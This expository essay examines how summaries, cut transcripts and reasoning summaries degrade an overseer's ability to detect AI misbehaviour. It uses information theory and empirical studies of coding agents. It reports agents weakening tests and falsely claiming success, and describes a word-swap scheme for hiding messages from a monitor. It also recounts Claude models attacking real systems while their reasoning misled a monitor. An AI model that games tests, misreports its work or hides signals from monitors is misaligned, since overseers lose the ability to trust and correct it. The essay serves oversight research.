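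If an agent uses a key before anyone has looked up who owns it, a reviewer can't tell from the transcript whether the use was authorized, however closely they read it. The information has to come from another source, such as a rule that makes the system look up the owner before the key works.

Once the fact appears, detection is possible but can still be hard. A monitor of the agents' internal activations predicted later violations with an AUC of only 0.58 right after the agents read the fact, and 0.94 once they had finished reasoning and were about to act.

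The bound holds for matched pairs. Outside the laboratory, unauthorized actions may be more common in some projects than in others, and a monitor could use that pattern to do better than chance before it receives the decisive fact. But it would be detecting risky circumstances, so it would flag authorized actions in the same circumstances just as often.

### Measuring partial loss

Most channels weaken a difference without erasing it. Total variation, the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any judge of a view can reach, measures what remains. To calculate it, take each possible view, find the difference between its probability in B cases and in A cases, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

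TV = ½ × sum over all views of |P(view in B cases) − P(view in A cases)|

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once where a view becomes more likely and once where another becomes less likely. TV is 0 when each view is equally likely under both kinds of case, and 1 when the two kinds have no view in common.

TV also determines the best possible accuracy when A and B cases are equally common. A judge with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F is then right with probability ½H + ½(1 − F), which equals ½ + ½(H − F). The largest possible value of H − F is TV, so:

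best accuracy at equal odds = (1 + TV) ÷ 2

Suppose the full record shows a suspicious test edit in 90 percent of cases like record B and in 5 percent of cases like record A. A summarizer leaves out many edits and describes harmless ones in the same words as suspicious ones. Its summaries mention a test edit in 30 percent of B cases and 20 percent of A cases. A second summarizer condenses these summaries into a digest, keeping half of the mentions at random. The overseer has no other evidence.

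| View | Edit appears in B cases | Edit appears in A cases | TV | Best accuracy at equal odds | Chance of B if an edit appears, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 92.5% | 15% |
| Summary | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 55% | 1.5% |
| Digest | 15% | 10% | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.5% |
| Closing message | never | never | 0 | 50% | – |

The summary is still accurate in that every edit it mentions took place. But even a judge who uses it perfectly is right only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing at random.

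The last column of the table uses a more realistic base rate of 100 B cases and 9,900 A cases in 10,000 repairs. The summaries mention a test edit in 30 of the B cases and 1,980 of the A cases, so only 30 of the 2,010 mentions, or 1.5 percent, involve a real problem. The full records show a suspicious edit in 90 B cases and 495 A cases, so about 15 percent of these edits involve a real problem.

The second summarizer dropped mentions from A and B cases at the same rate, so a mention in the digest distinguishes A from B exactly as well as a mention in the summary. But the digest has only half as many mentions, and an overseer who judged it by how reliable its warnings are would not notice the loss.

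### Why processing cannot raise TV

No amount of rewriting could have made the digest more informative than the summary it came from. The proof is short:

1. Take any rule for judging the digest, and call its hit rate H and its false-alarm rate F.
2. A person who has only the summary can produce a digest from it by the same procedure, random choices included, and then apply the rule.
3. This person gets the same H and F.
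4. Every gap between H and F that a judge of the digest can reach is therefore also within reach of a judge of the summary, so the summary's TV is at least as large.

Randomness in step 2 gives the judge no advantage over using the best single rule. A judge who chooses at random between several rules gets the average of their gaps, and at least one of those rules does at least as well as that average.

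This is one form of the data-processing inequality. It applies only if whoever writes the digest works from the summary alone. A second summarizer that went back to the full record could mention edits that the first one missed. The inequality also describes what a perfect judge could do, and real readers may still work better with a shorter view.

### Channels that nobody can rank

We can use the same idea of imitation to compare any two channels. One channel is at least as informative as another if someone who sees only the first could use it to produce the second's view, perhaps with some random choices, and get the right frequencies for every kind of case. Statisticians call this conversion garbling. In *Blackwell Boundaries*, Liu (2026) applies the idea to monitoring, where an overseer can always degrade a rich log into a poorer one but can't necessarily reconstruct the rich log from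 the poorer one.

In the payment example, an overseer with the full record could imitate the summary by announcing a test edit in about 31 percent of the cases that contain a suspicious edit and about 19 percent of the rest. The overseer would then announce a test edit in 30 percent of B cases and 20 percent of A cases. No procedure can reconstruct the full record from the summary.

The statistician David Blackwell proved that a garbling of a channel is never more useful than the original channel, whatever the decision and the losses from error. He also proved the converse, that a channel which is never more useful than another for any decision must be a garbling of it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) dates the theorem to 1951. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes it as in some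 sense stronger than the data-processing inequality, because it gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

For many pairs of channels, neither is a garbling of the other. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) makes this point about channels in general. For example, suppose an alert for deleted tests fires in half of B cases and never in A cases, while a list of edited test files has an entry in every B case and in half of A cases. Both channels have a TV of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.75, though neither is a garbling of the other.

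With 100 B cases among 10,000 repairs, the alert catches 50 of them with no false alarms. The file list catches all 100 but also flags 4,950 good repairs. The alert is the better choice unless a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who picks one of them for everybody is therefore also deciding for everybody whether a miss is that bad.

How channels rank can also depend on what the overseer wants to know. Liu considers an agent that either works honestly or misbehaves in one of two ways. To make one pair of Liu's channels concrete, suppose an unusually long log appears in 50 percent of honest runs, 80 percent of runs that tamper with tests and 20 percent of runs that skip work. Log length then helps distinguish any two of these kinds of run. But if the two kinds of misbehavior are equally common, long logs appear in half of misbehaving runs, the same share as in honest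 runs, so log length doesn't help an overseer judge whether a single run was honest.

For the other channel in the pair, the rates are 50, 60 and about 27 percent. This channel is worse than log length at separating any two of the three kinds of run. But its average for misbehaving runs is about 43 percent, so it gives slight evidence about honesty, while log length gives none. Observing more runs makes log length more useful, but Liu proves that, for any number of independent observations, the other channel is still better for some decision.

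*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that one channel can be strictly worse than another for a broad question, such as whether a run was honest, but not for a more detailed one, such as what kind of run it was. This can happen even if the first channel's output depends only on the answer to the broad question. An overseer therefore can't assume that the better channel for one question is also better for others.

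### What repetition recovers

In the payment example, an overseer can learn almost nothing from a single summary but can learn more from many. Suppose one model always behaves as in record B and another as in record A. The overseer counts how many summaries from one of the models mention a test edit.

Over 155 sessions, the A model produces 31 mentions on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The B model produces 46 or 47, with a standard deviation of nearly 6. If the overseer flags any model with 40 or more mentions, the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent and the hit rate about 90 percent. The usual formula for the number of sessions is:

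n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 1.282 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)]² ≈ 155

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5 percent false alarms and 90 percent hits. The digest gives 15 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms, so the same formula requires about 362 sessions. The full record needs only one session because it already gives 90 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms.

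If the rates are equal, the denominator is zero and no number of sessions is enough. This can happen even when the channel passes on a lot of detail. For example, if a summarizer mentions a test edit in 20 percent of cases whether or not the edit was suspicious, its summaries will vary, but the variation won't help a reader tell A from B.

Equal rates may, however, hold only for a particular mix of tasks, so varying the tasks can reveal a difference that would stay hidden in any number of sessions of the usual work. Mahran shows this for an AI that hides a message in its outputs. Suppose an agent normally ends half its reports with "Done" and half with "Finished", and signals to an accomplice by swapping the two words. Counting the words would reveal no change. But if the overseer gives the agent only tasks on which it would normally write "Done", every report will end with "Finished" and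 the swap will be obvious.

The figure of 155 also assumes the best case for detection, in which the model misbehaves in every session. If it misbehaves in one session in 100, the mention rate rises from 20 to only 20.1 percent, and the overseer needs about 1.4 million sessions. A slight change in the tasks could easily move the rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, so even that many sessions might not show whether the model is misbehaving.

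The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if every pair of samples has a correlation of ρ, any number of samples provides no more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent ones. If the correlation is just 0.02, perhaps because all the sessions come from one project, the limit is 50, so the overseer could never collect the equivalent of 155 independent sessions.

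Even when repetition works, the overseer learns only that this model tends to weaken tests, and still doesn't know which of the 155 repairs are bad.

### Loss over many stages

Small losses add up when information passes through many stages. Suppose each stage passes on whether there was a suspicious edit, but gets it wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction. The gap between B and A cases then shrinks by 20 percent at each stage, from 85 points in the full record to 68 after one stage, 28 after five, 9 after ten and less than 1 after twenty.

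Emadi studies this kind of decay in factories and in AI reasoning. In both, an inspector who wants to know whether an earlier step was good or bad may be able to check only the final result. Emadi measures the difference between the two cases with the chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared differences in probability. The number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is roughly the inverse of their divergence.

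Each later step preserves at most a share η (eta) of the divergence. In the 10 percent error example, η is 0.64, the square of 0.8. If a good and a bad step differ by Δ² at first, then after k further steps the difference is at most:

η^k × Δ²

The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the distance between the step and the result. Turned around, the formula shows how far back an inspector with n samples can see. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon:

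critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) ÷ ln(1 ÷ η)

With a million samples and a Δ² of 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. Collecting more data helps little, because doubling the samples at an η of 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. Inspecting an intermediate step works better because it restarts the decay from that point. Emadi shows that evenly spaced inspections are best for the step that is hardest to judge when all stages lose information at the same rate. When the rates differ, inspections should be closest together where the loss is fastest.

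The result applies to overseers who can judge whether steps were right only by looking at the outcome. In Emadi's model, all the steps are visible but nobody has marked them as correct or incorrect. A reviewer who can recognize a weakened test by reading it has information that the model leaves out.

Emadi also assumes that every stage blurs the difference at least a little, which isn't true of everything an agent does. In record B, the weakened test stays in the project's files, so comparing the old and new files after 100 more steps would show the edit as clearly as at the start. Decay is a greater danger for things that leave no lasting trace, such as the agent's reason for the edit, especially when each summary is based on the previous one.

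### Undetectable from what, by whom and compared with what?

These limits all depend on the view, which includes everything that reaches the overseer. Records A and B end with identical messages, but if the interface also shows how long each job took, record B may stand out because the agent spent extra time on the failing test. A link to the code changes is also part of the view if the overseer can open it.

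The overseer's background knowledge matters as much. Suppose a project has a rule against editing tests, so that summaries of honest repairs mention a test edit in only 2 percent of cases, while summaries of B cases still mention one in 30 percent. At a 1 percent base rate, the same wording in a summary now means a 13 percent chance of a B case, up from 1.5 percent.

The choice of which cases to compare can also change the result a lot, as the texture metamers show. Freeman and Simoncelli's viewers compared synthetic images only with each other. Wallis and colleagues point out that this can give trivial results. For example, two patches of random noise that match a photograph's brightness and contrast are hard to tell apart, although neither looks anything like the photograph.

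They therefore repeated the test with 20 photographs. Viewers saw three images in a row, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They could easily distinguish an original photograph from a synthetic version made with regions half as wide as their distance from the center of gaze. For pictures of grass, gravel and similar textures, the synthetic version passed as the original only when that ratio was below about 0.36. For scenes with faces, buildings or text, it had to be below about 0.22.

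Broderick and colleagues found the same kind of dependence with two simpler models of vision. They also found that synthetic images were easier to tell apart from each other when the generation process started from photographs instead of random noise.

Claims about oversight have the same weakness. A summary that lists edited files lets a developer tell record B from honest repairs that leave the tests alone, but not from honest repairs in which the agent updated one test for a good reason. A developer who tried the summary on only one kind of honest repair would conclude that it reveals tampering if those repairs left the tests alone, and that it hides tampering if they included a test update.

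## What do summaries of AI behavior leave out?

Every summary leaves out most of the record it describes. This harms oversight only if the missing part would have helped distinguish bad cases from good ones. Researchers have looked for such losses in coding agents' reports on their own work and in the shortened reasoning that AI companies show instead of a model's full reasoning trace.

### How much of its work an agent reports

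*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The surrounding software logged each of the agents' 355,942 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. Because the agent doesn't write this log, an outsider can use it to check the agent's self-report, which is its final message.

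A language model split each report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched any claim that named a file or command to an action in the log, and a model acting as adjudicator handled the claims that the rules couldn't place. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6 percent of actions.

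The counting method accounts for much of this figure. Each claim can match only one action, and the median session had 59 actions while the median report had four claims. Four claims can cover at most 7 percent of 59 actions, however informative they are. If an agent reports that it renamed a function in 12 files, the measure counts one edit as reported and 11 as omitted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their estimate of omission conservative because the adjudicator tended to accept doubtful matches, but the limit of one action per claim pushes the estimate up.

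They also measured recoverability, which is what a reader could work out from the report. They gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the actions the text implied, sorted into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organizing tasks, and other. They compared the list with the log using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when the list misses actions or contains wrong ones. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log, and the median was 0.14.

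This score also depends heavily on length. A reader who names four actions, all correctly, gets an F1 of only 0.13 if the log contains 59. The model was also instructed not to fill in actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. An ideal observer who knows how agents usually work would fill them in, and so would a developer who has seen agents open dozens of files before changing one. Recoverability therefore measures what reports spell out, and a well-informed judge could infer more.

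### Routine steps and decisive steps

Suppose record B in the payment example contains 59 actions, and the agent reports only that it found the cause, changed the retry code, relaxed the bank-transfer test, and got all 40 tests to pass. Omission is at least 93 percent, but the overseer has learned what matters. If another report described every action except the test edit, omission would be under 2 percent, but the overseer would miss the one step they needed to see.

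We can't tell whether self-reports hide misbehavior without knowing how often they mention decisive steps, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not measure. They counted 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting whole folders, but did not count how many of these the reports mentioned. These commands make up 0.3 percent of all actions, so the average omission rate would be almost the same whether agents reported all of them or none.

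If agents chose what to mention at random, about 9 percent of reports on cases like record B would mention the test edit. Agents probably don't choose at random. They may well mention edits more often than file reads, which would help the overseer, or leave out edits that make the work look bad, which would make oversight harder. We can't tell from an average over all actions which tendency is stronger.

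A report that leaves out more than usual is also only a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to help anyone decide which sessions to inspect.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Agents often state a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble that plan more than they resemble the work. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the six action types, then measured how much of the report's sequence occurs, in the same order, in each of the other two. They call the difference the repair index:

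repair = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

Suppose the agent in the payment case plans to read the retry code, change it and run the tests. Instead, it runs the tests first, then reads the code and changes it. It reports, "Read the retry code, changed it and ran the tests." All three steps took place, but the new code is untested. The report matches the whole plan but only two-thirds of the log, so the index is about 0.33.

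In the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the median index was zero and 39 percent of sessions had a positive index, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the actual work. But the index rose with divergence, the share of planned steps that the agent failed to carry out in the planned order. The rank correlation was 0.55, and adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the trend. Reports did tend to resemble the plan more when agents had departed furthest from it.

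However, part of this trend follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the entire plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the index can't be above zero. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the index can go, so some rise would be likely even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. The positive values at high divergence are better evidence of drift than the correlation is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't infer intent from these values, and they note that an index based on about four claims per report is coarse.

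Overseers have often already read and approved the plan, so a report that repeats it will look familiar. In the payment example, they could easily miss the loss of order.

### False claims of success

Agents also report actions and results that don't appear in the log. In one session, an agent said that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. Another said that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes into the project), but the log contained no command that would create one.

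Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common unsupported claims are but declined to draw a conclusion. The model they used to judge claims found 35.3 percent unsupported. They checked it by coding 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. They accepted 36 percent of these claims, while the model had accepted 67 percent. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 56 percent of claims, which is not much better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

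Because the model marked too many claims as supported, the true share of unsupported claims is probably above 35.3 percent. The hand coding doesn't provide a replacement figure because its sample was chosen to cover each type of verdict and so doesn't represent claims in general. A claim without support in the log may still be true if, for example, the tests passed in an earlier session.

Developers' complaints are another kind of evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample to be genuine.

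In about 23 percent of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its work, typically by announcing success too early. An agent might say that an upload or a deployment was finished, and the next turn would show that it had failed. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

The 23 percent is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false. A developer can object to a false report only after something exposes it. A visible failure does so within minutes. But if the payment code still charges some bank-transfer customers twice, the first complaint may come from a customer weeks later, and the conversation with the agent will contain no trace of it. The method therefore misses the false reports that are hardest to tell from true ones.

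Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the rate of all such episodes per user message fell, so misreports may not have become more frequent. Tang and colleagues also found that the rise was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools. Misreporting accounts for 27 percent of episodes in command-line sessions, compared with 20 percent in code editors. Command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, which could explain some of the increase.

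### Why companies summarize reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that reasoning summaries typically come from a cheaper and less capable model than the one that did the reasoning. For the Claude models in its comparison, the hidden trace was about five times as long as the summary users saw.

The main commercial reason for hiding reasoning traces is that competitors can train their own models on them and acquire much of the original model's reasoning ability. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several rival companies of collecting material from its models on a large scale to do this. Traces may also repeat confidential instructions, safety policies or private information that the model received.

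Readability is another reason to show users summaries instead of raw reasoning. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) observes that the traces of openly available models can be long and confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a fragment of GPT-5.5's reasoning about a web page that includes "Need maybe not need" and "Avoid maybe not." Few people would want to read pages of this, but the half-made decisions are evidence of how unsure the model was, and a summary such as "Planned a set of accessible components" would omit them.

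A summary can protect trade secrets and read well but still leave out information an overseer needs. Neither goal gives a company much reason to check for such omissions.

### What reasoning summaries drop

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compares summaries with full traces for 33 solutions to competition mathematics problems, 18 by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 by GPT-5.6-Sol. In one solution, the model tentatively recalled a value and then computed it properly, but the summary presented the recollection as definite. Another summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics.

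In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the answer appears before the derivation. The model may have remembered the problem, or found the answer quickly and then checked it. A summary that gave only the derivation would make all nine look like ordinary calculation. Even if every sentence in it were true, the summary would omit important evidence about whether the model can solve new problems.

Some omissions are probably harmless. *EchoCoT* (2026) describes a summary in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 "is ready to implement the solution," although the trace already contained the detailed code. If that code also appears in the answer, the reader loses little. The trace would matter more if the model had considered and rejected a safer version.

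Sometimes the summary is empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested OpenAI models on human rights cases, reports empty summaries in 50, 20 and 7 percent of calls under three prompt settings. OpenAI still billed for thousands of tokens of reasoning in those calls. Someone who sees only the summaries cannot tell these calls apart, whatever the model considered in each.

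The content of summaries also varies with how long the model works. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, 2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references relevant to each of 1,000 scientific papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. A program that checked the references against bibliographic databases verified 78 percent at low effort and 85 percent at high effort. The median reasoning summary grew from 74 words to 248.

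Summaries of high-effort runs expressed caution, such as doubt about whether a reference was accurate, more often than summaries of low-effort runs. Longer summaries also expressed it more often. At high effort, caution appeared in 53 percent of summaries with 51–100 tokens and in 99 percent of those with more than 600. A short summary may therefore contain no doubts because the model had none or because the summarizer left them out for lack of space. The same problem affects the 138 low-effort and 101 high-effort runs that had no summary. Mobini and colleagues scored these runs as showing no caution, and acknowledge that this makes missing information look like an absence of the behavior.

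Low-effort summaries also more often mentioned the list's format and organization, while high-effort ones more often mentioned seminal works and publication dates. Because OpenAI hides the full traces, nobody outside the company can tell how much of this difference comes from the model's reasoning and how much comes from the summarizer.

Within each effort level, papers whose summaries expressed more caution had neither consistently better nor consistently worse references. Mobini and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues in which uncertain wording in full reasoning traces was associated with wrong answers. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast doesn't establish that summarizing removes this signal. Harder papers could also produce both more caution and worse references, which would obscure any link between checking and accuracy.

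### Comparing summaries with full traces

As Mobini and colleagues describe it, *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares how well one can judge whether an answer is correct from the response, a model-written summary of the reasoning, the full trace or signals inside the model. The experiment covered five open-weight models and three benchmarks. Summaries provided most of the information that full traces did for ranking answers by correctness when the judge did not have the original prompt, but added little when the judge had it.

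An overseer usually has the prompt, so the less encouraging result is closer to practice. Both results are also about correctness. A summary could keep nearly everything that helps predict a wrong answer and still omit the sentence in which a model decides to weaken a test.

One test measured how often AI monitors caught agents carrying out an unrelated task alongside their assigned one. The evaluators set each monitor to flag about 5 percent of innocent runs. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5's raw traces, and the monitors' average catch rate rose from 52 to 80 percent when they could read these as well as the agent's outputs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose traces the evaluators had only in summarized form, the rate rose from 72 to 78 percent.

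Summarizing may explain why Claude's reasoning helped monitors so much less than GPT-5's did. The evaluators also suggest that monitors already caught Claude very often without its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the difference. GPT-5's raw traces eliminated 28 of every 48 misses, or 58 percent, while Claude's summaries eliminated 6 of every 28, or 21 percent. But the misses that remained for Claude may have been the hardest cases, and the evaluators warn that the two sets of runs are not directly comparable. Testing the same monitors on the raw and the summarized traces of the same runs would show whether summarizing is responsible.

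### Four kinds of loss

These cases involve four kinds of loss, which affect an ideal observer differently. The table applies them to the payment example.

| Loss | Example | Effect on an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out the test edit | Creates metamers if it always happens, weakens the evidence if it sometimes happens |
| Smoothing | "Relaxed the failing test" becomes "adjusted a test" | Creates metamers among repairs that edit a test |
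| Changed emphasis | Nine sentences cover the retry code and half a sentence covers the test | None, as long as the half-sentence still describes the edit |
| Invention | "All tests pass," though the agent never ran them | Creates metamers if the claim appears whether or not the tests ran, otherwise weakens the evidence |

Summaries can also change emphasis, and readers with limited attention can miss important evidence that gets only half a sentence. Because the evidence is still in the summary, any drop in their performance comes from using it less efficiently, and highlighting the half-sentence could reverse that drop. If a second summarizer then keeps only the main points, the half-sentence is removed and readers of the new summary can't recover the evidence from it.

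Smoothing a step into neutral language is harder to notice than omitting it, because the summary still mentions the step. If a summarizer uses the same neutral phrase for every test edit, a weakened test and a legitimate update look identical, and collecting more summaries won't distinguish them. If it occasionally keeps a revealing word, some evidence survives. Removing every "I think" likewise makes confident and doubtful runs look alike, while removing only most of them leaves a weak signal that an overseer could detect over many runs.

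A made-up claim in a summary can mislead readers as well as deprive them of evidence. Suppose agents run the tests in 90 percent of repairs but report "All tests pass" every time. A reader who knows this learns nothing from the message and still puts the chance that the tests ran at 90 percent, while a reader who trusts the message puts it at 100 percent. If agents made the false claim in only 40 percent of the untested repairs, the message would raise the informed reader's estimate to about 96 percent, and its absence would show that the tests hadn't run.

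An omission can be evidence if another channel reveals what the agent left out. Suppose all 50 bad repairs in a month involve a test edit, and agents mention 20 percent of those edits. Of the 950 good repairs, 10 percent involve a test edit, and agents mention 80 percent of those edits. An overseer who has only the reports sees no mention of an edit in 80 percent of bad repairs and 92 percent of good ones, so the lack of a mention barely helps the overseer tell them apart.

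If the overseer also has an edited-file list that the agent can't alter, it shows 145 repairs with a test edit, which the overseer can divide using the agent's reports. Of the 86 repairs where the agent mentioned the edit, 10 (12 percent) are bad, compared with 40 of the 59 (68 percent) where it didn't. With the file list alone, the overseer would have had 145 repairs to check, about a third of them bad, and no indication of where to start.

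## What do cut transcripts, outcome scores and dashboards hide?

A summary loses evidence because the person or model writing it selects what to mention. Cut transcripts, outcome scores and dashboards follow fixed rules instead, such as keeping the last few steps, the final result or the average. This makes it easier to calculate what they lose, provided we know where the decisive evidence tends to be.

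### Seeing only the last 20 steps

Suppose a record has 200 steps, the overseer sees the last 20, and the decisive step is equally likely to be anywhere. In 10 percent of bad cases, it falls in the visible part. In the other 90 percent, assume that the last 20 steps look just as they would in an acceptable case, so the overseer flags them at the false-alarm rate, F. Even an overseer who recognizes every visible decisive step then faces a limit:

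hit rate ≤ 0.10 + 0.90 × F

At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the overseer can catch at most 14.5 percent of bad repairs. In the payment example, that is about 7 of the month's 50, compared with 2 or 3 by flagging at random. The total variation distance is at most 0.10. A more careful reader can't beat the 14.5 percent limit, because it already assumes perfect recognition. Showing 40 steps would raise the limit to 24 percent, but showing the first 10 and the last 10 would leave it unchanged.

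The limit changes if decisive steps cluster. It would be 62 percent if 60 percent of those steps fell in the visible part of the transcript, and about 7 percent if only 2 percent did.

### Where decisive steps fall

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured where coding agents went wrong when they failed to fix software bugs. They restored each failed run to its state after various steps, let the agent continue many times from each one, and recorded how often it succeeded. They defined the decisive step as the one where this success rate dropped most. In 47 failed runs by one agent, the decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through, and in 35 of them it came no later than the agent's first edit. The median was almost the same for a weaker agent.

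Showing only the last steps would hide most of the decisive ones, but even a full transcript may not reveal them. In about 81 percent of the decisive steps, the agent only read something, such as a file that led it to a wrong diagnosis. Four AI judges given the full transcript identified the decisive step in 7 of 188 answers. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no single step accounted for most of the drop.

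These were ordinary failures, and misaligned steps may cluster at other points in a run. In record B of the payment example, the agent weakens the test only after its own fix has failed, so the weakening probably comes late in the run.

Published figures on where failures occur also depend on how researchers label them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared several collections of failed runs. In one benchmark, the step labeled as the failure came on average 37 percent of the way through the run in one part and 46 percent in another. In their own customer-service runs, it came 98 percent of the way through. Most of those agents had given up, and the labeling rule marks the point where they did so. In a larger set of 596 such failures, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66. A designer who tested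 a view of only the last 20 steps on these runs would think it nearly perfect.

### Steps that leave traces

An overseer may also catch a decisive step that is out of view if it has visible consequences. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separates root errors from the later errors they cause, and notes that a run can succeed despite an error if a later step makes up for it. In record B, if the agent lists its changes just before finishing, the weakened test appears in the last 20 steps even if the agent edited it much earlier.

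Suppose half of the hidden decisive steps leave a trace that the overseer recognizes and that never appears in acceptable cases. The overseer can then recognize 55 percent of bad cases, and the limit rises from 14.5 percent to about 57 percent.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

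One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, took 1,881 actions. By action 69 it had decided to upload a malicious software package to a public repository, and when the session ended it was preparing another one. An overseer who saw only its last 20 actions would probably be alarmed, but wouldn't see the original decision, made more than 1,800 actions before the end. An internal research model took 1,329 actions and began breaking into other organizations' systems at action 772. At action 1,238 it recognized a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. Its last 20 actions began more than 70 actions later, so an overseer who saw only those could easily miss the attack.

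A link from the truncated view to the full record helps overseers who know what they are looking for. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested an AI agent that needed a fact from the missing part of its truncated history. The agent answered correctly in 15 of 200 cases when it couldn't look the fact up again, and in all 200 when it could. But the agent knew which fact it needed, while an overseer of the payment code may have no reason to look for an edited test.

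### Leaving out the reasoning

Some views keep every step but remove one kind of evidence, often the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, compares AI monitors that read a model's reasoning trace with monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. It covers 13 evaluations of three types:

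- Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behavior.
- Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

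*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the metric, g-mean², is the monitor's hit rate multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. The overseer who caught 90 percent of bad repairs with 2 percent false alarms would score 0.88. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, but one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so a low score above zero isn't proof that a monitor has learned anything.

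In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning trace than with actions and outputs alone. The gap can be large, as it was for GPT-5's raw traces in the side-task test. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. This helped the monitors, but less so when the monitors saw only the answer and not the new reasoning behind it. Monitors generally did well with reasoning, but there were exceptions, including a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in which they did very poorly.

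Part of the advantage comes from the questions used in these evaluations. Several are about why a model acted as it did, and two models can take the same action for different reasons. An overseer can tell from the actions whether an agent edited a test, but the reasoning matters more when the overseer has to decide whether the edit was honest.

More evidence can't make an ideal monitor less accurate. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures the value of a reasoning trace as how much more accurate an ideal monitor is when it sees both the trace and the prompt than when it sees only the prompt.

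Real monitors can do worse when they are given the reasoning trace. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the incident transcripts, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning included and about 50 percent without it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attacks as harmless. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor like this even when the model isn't trying to deceive it.

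The reasoning seems to have misled people too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Other evidence in the transcript suggested the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems.

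The opposite happened with the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the harm the model had caused, but flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

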